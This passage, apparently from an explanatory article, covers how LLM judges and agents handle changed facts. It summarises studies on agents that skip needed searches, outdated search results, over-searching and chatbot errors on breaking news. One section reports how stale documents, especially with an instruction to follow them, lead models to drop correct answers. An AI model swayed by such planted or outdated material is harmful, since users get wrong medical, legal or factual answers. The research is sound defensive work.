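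### When agents don't look

WIRED's question to ChatGPT about the capture of Maduro mentioned the event, but requests often contain no hint that anything has changed.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests agents on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, taken from Wikidata, an open database. It asks two questions about each event, one direct and one indirect. For Anne Hidalgo's departure, the direct question asks whether she is currently serving as mayor of Paris. The indirect question doesn't mention her. It asks which leaders of major European capitals should sign a pledge about urban planning on behalf of their cities, and an agent fails if it recommends her.

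The researchers tested eight models with search tools, at low and high reasoning effort. At high effort, models asked directly whether a person had died were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all configurations. When the request didn't raise that question, accuracy with the companies' own search tools fell by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. For people who had left office, the median drops were smaller, at 15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 at low effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check offices more readily because officeholders change routinely.

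For each agent, the researchers kept only the requests where it had recommended the person in all three of its trial runs without search, so it always started from a firm, outdated assumption. The resulting error rates are therefore less useful for predicting ordinary chatbot errors, but more relevant to a judge that is sure Hidalgo is still mayor.

Most of the failures about deaths happened because the agent never ran a search that could have revealed the death. The researchers also ran the models with a shared search tool so that they could see every search. In 13 of the 15 configurations that used it, at least 75% of these failures involved no such search. On a common set of 200 requests, GPT-5.4 ran no search for 58.5% at low effort, and it got 26.0% right. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% and got 90.5% right.

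Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the search on 68% of its requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it ran at least two searches, it was right nearly 80% of the time, about as often as the other models.

The prompt in these tests already included the date, the model's training cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. Adding the same three lines to a judge's prompt may not make the judge search.

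Longer thinking can help a judge by getting it to search for facts it didn't learn in training. Across seven models, moving from low to high effort cut failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by nearly as much, 28.1 points. Kimi K2.6 was an exception, with 78.5% accuracy at both settings. It already searched for most of the deaths at low effort, so it had few failures of this kind for longer thinking to prevent.

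### Is grading more like the direct question?

The agents in BlindToChange were answering requests rather than grading answers, and judges might well do better. The answer "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" names the person and the office, just as the direct question does, so the judge doesn't have to think of her first. The judge also has less to check, because it can stop once it marks the answer wrong, while an agent that discovers someone it recommended has died has to find a replacement and check that person too. The large gains on the accuracy task, where the claim was also in the prompt, also suggest that judges would do better.

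On the other hand, the direct question tells the agent which fact to doubt. A grading prompt asks only whether the answer is correct, and a judge whose training data names Hidalgo thousands of times may see nothing to look up. Even the direct question didn't always work. Qwen3.7-Max, with its own company's search tool, got 21.0% of the direct questions about deaths right at low effort and 100% at high effort. (The researchers counted expressions of uncertainty as wrong, so some of the low score may be honest doubt.)

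Long answers also rely on unstated claims. One request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. An answer that suggests Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, depends on the unstated claim that he is alive. A judge that checks only the stated claims would miss the problem.

Grading a short factual answer is probably closer to the direct question, and grading a page of advice closer to the indirect one. Even with short answers, an outdated judge might look up "Emmanuel Grégoire", which conflicts with its memory, but have no reason to look up "Anne Hidalgo", which agrees with it. If judges behave this way, a search tool would reduce false rejections more than false acceptances. Nobody seems to have checked, though a log of which answers a judge looks up would be enough to test it.

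A developer can also have the grading script, instead of the judge, control when to search. The script could first run a filter like the one Jiang and colleagues used to find time-sensitive questions, and then search for every question the filter flags. This should work for the question about the mayor of Paris, but the filter might miss the request about the book foreword, which doesn't look time-sensitive.

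### Search results that are out of date

A judge that searches the web may still find an outdated page. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a small search engine over current and older versions of Wikipedia articles. When it ranked results by relevance alone, the top five included an outdated version for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated version to 50%, but also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

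An outdated passage can make a model less accurate even when it also has a current one. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when given a current passage and a related but unhelpful one. When an outdated passage replaced the unhelpful one, its accuracy fell to 83.0% and its share of wrong answers rose from 4.1% to 10.1%. The accuracy of two smaller models fell by 22 and 24 points. Every passage had a date, and the prompt included an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

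The order of the passages also affected models differently. Llama 3.1 70B got 90.1% right with the newest passage first and 75.1% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, getting 70.0% right compared with 42.1% with the newest first. These are 2024 models, and newer judges may be less sensitive to order, but testing a judge for this takes only a few minutes.

Outdated pages can also mislead a model that already knows the current answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, such as a treatment that doctors no longer routinely recommend. It measures how often a model that had answered correctly by itself gave a wrong answer after reading an outdated document.

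In one of their experiments, this happened to a Llama model in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

Telling a judge to trust search results over its memory should help if its memory is outdated and the results are current. But the same instruction makes an old page more harmful, so a judge with recent training data could grade worse with search than without it.

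Ahmed and colleagues also found that models handle an outdated document better when the prompt states when it stopped applying. They showed models the same old document with two different dates for the question, one from when the document still applied and one from after its replacement. The models gave much the same answer both times, although the prompt contained the dates they needed. When the prompt also gave the document's expiry date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave the expiry date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

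A note that reads "Anne Hidalgo was mayor until late March 2026" should therefore work much better than "article from February 2026", but writing it requires knowing the expiry date. A web page rarely shows when its information expired, and gaps in an official record of changes misled all the judges that Shah and colleagues tested. For an office, though, the judge can find the expiry date by searching for the day the successor took over.

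Sorting search results by date before the model sees them is a weaker fix. In tests on medicine and law, it reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could move an old document to the top.

### Breaking news

In the first hours after an event, a web search may find no reliable page. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and logged 39 major errors in five months. Some of these errors came after Full Fact had published an article on the claim, so a correction was already on the web. The count can't be used as an error rate, because the fact-checkers chose claims likely to mislead. But a judge that looks up a story while a false version is spreading finds the same pages.

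The charity's other trial used more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were often accurate but sometimes presented outdated information as current. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the trial. Two months is enough time for search results to update, so DeepSeek either didn't search or relied on an old page.

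Several chatbots also changed their answers from day to day. They sometimes said England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and sometimes said 2022. A judge that did this would mark the same answer correct one day and wrong another.

Recent sources don't guarantee a correct figure either. TRT Haber describes how Gemini calculated the number of people who reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The result, 12,210, still included the arrivals on 1 August. A judge that calculated its own reference answer this way would mark the official figure as wrong.

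For claims about events from the last few days, the judge should probably answer "cannot tell" and check again a week later. It should also save the search date with the verdict, so that nobody later mistakes an early guess for a settled answer.

### The price of searching too much

A judge that searches for everything wastes money and may become less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half had no good answer because they were about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), rested on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or left out something essential.

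The researchers measured cost in tokens per correct answer, where declining an unanswerable question also counts as correct:

(tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches) ÷ number of correct answers

The weights reflect typical prices for models and searches. On average across the nine models:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
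| Declined the unanswerable ones | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correct answer | 382 | 765 |

Search doubled the cost of a correct answer and made the models more likely to answer questions they should have declined. A judge with search could therefore return "cannot tell" less often when that is the right verdict. The models declined more often when the search results contained statements that nobody knew the answer.

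With search available, OpenAI's o4-mini used 517 tokens per correct answer at low reasoning effort and 1,492 at high effort, while its overall accuracy slipped from 60.4% to 60.0%. In BlindToChange, however, high effort got GPT-5.4 to search. The results probably differ because of the questions. Extra effort helps when a model would otherwise skip a search it needs, but the questions o4-mini answered mostly concerned settled facts or had no answer.

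D'Angelo lists prices from November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of the tokens. He puts the added delay at two to five seconds per check. At high effort, GPT-5.4 ran a median of 16 searches per request about deaths, which would come to 16 cents per answer at that price. One of the sample configurations for promptfoo limits the judge to five searches.

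The easiest way to save money is to search once per question instead of once per answer. A team that compares ten systems on 1,000 questions has 10,000 answers to grade. At $0.01 per search, searching for every answer would cost $100, while searching for every question would cost $10. If only 100 of the questions are time-sensitive and the team searches for just those, the cost falls to $1. The judge also grades every system against the same evidence, which separate searches on different days can't ensure.

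The saved result can include the outdated answer as well as the current one. Ahmed and colleagues gave a judge both answers and asked it to label each response as current, outdated or unclear. The judge's labels matched the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 responses. A judge whose prompt names Grégoire and Hidalgo and gives the date of the handover does not need to search for the mayor of Paris, but it would still need to search to check other claims in an answer, such as the size of Grégoire's majority.
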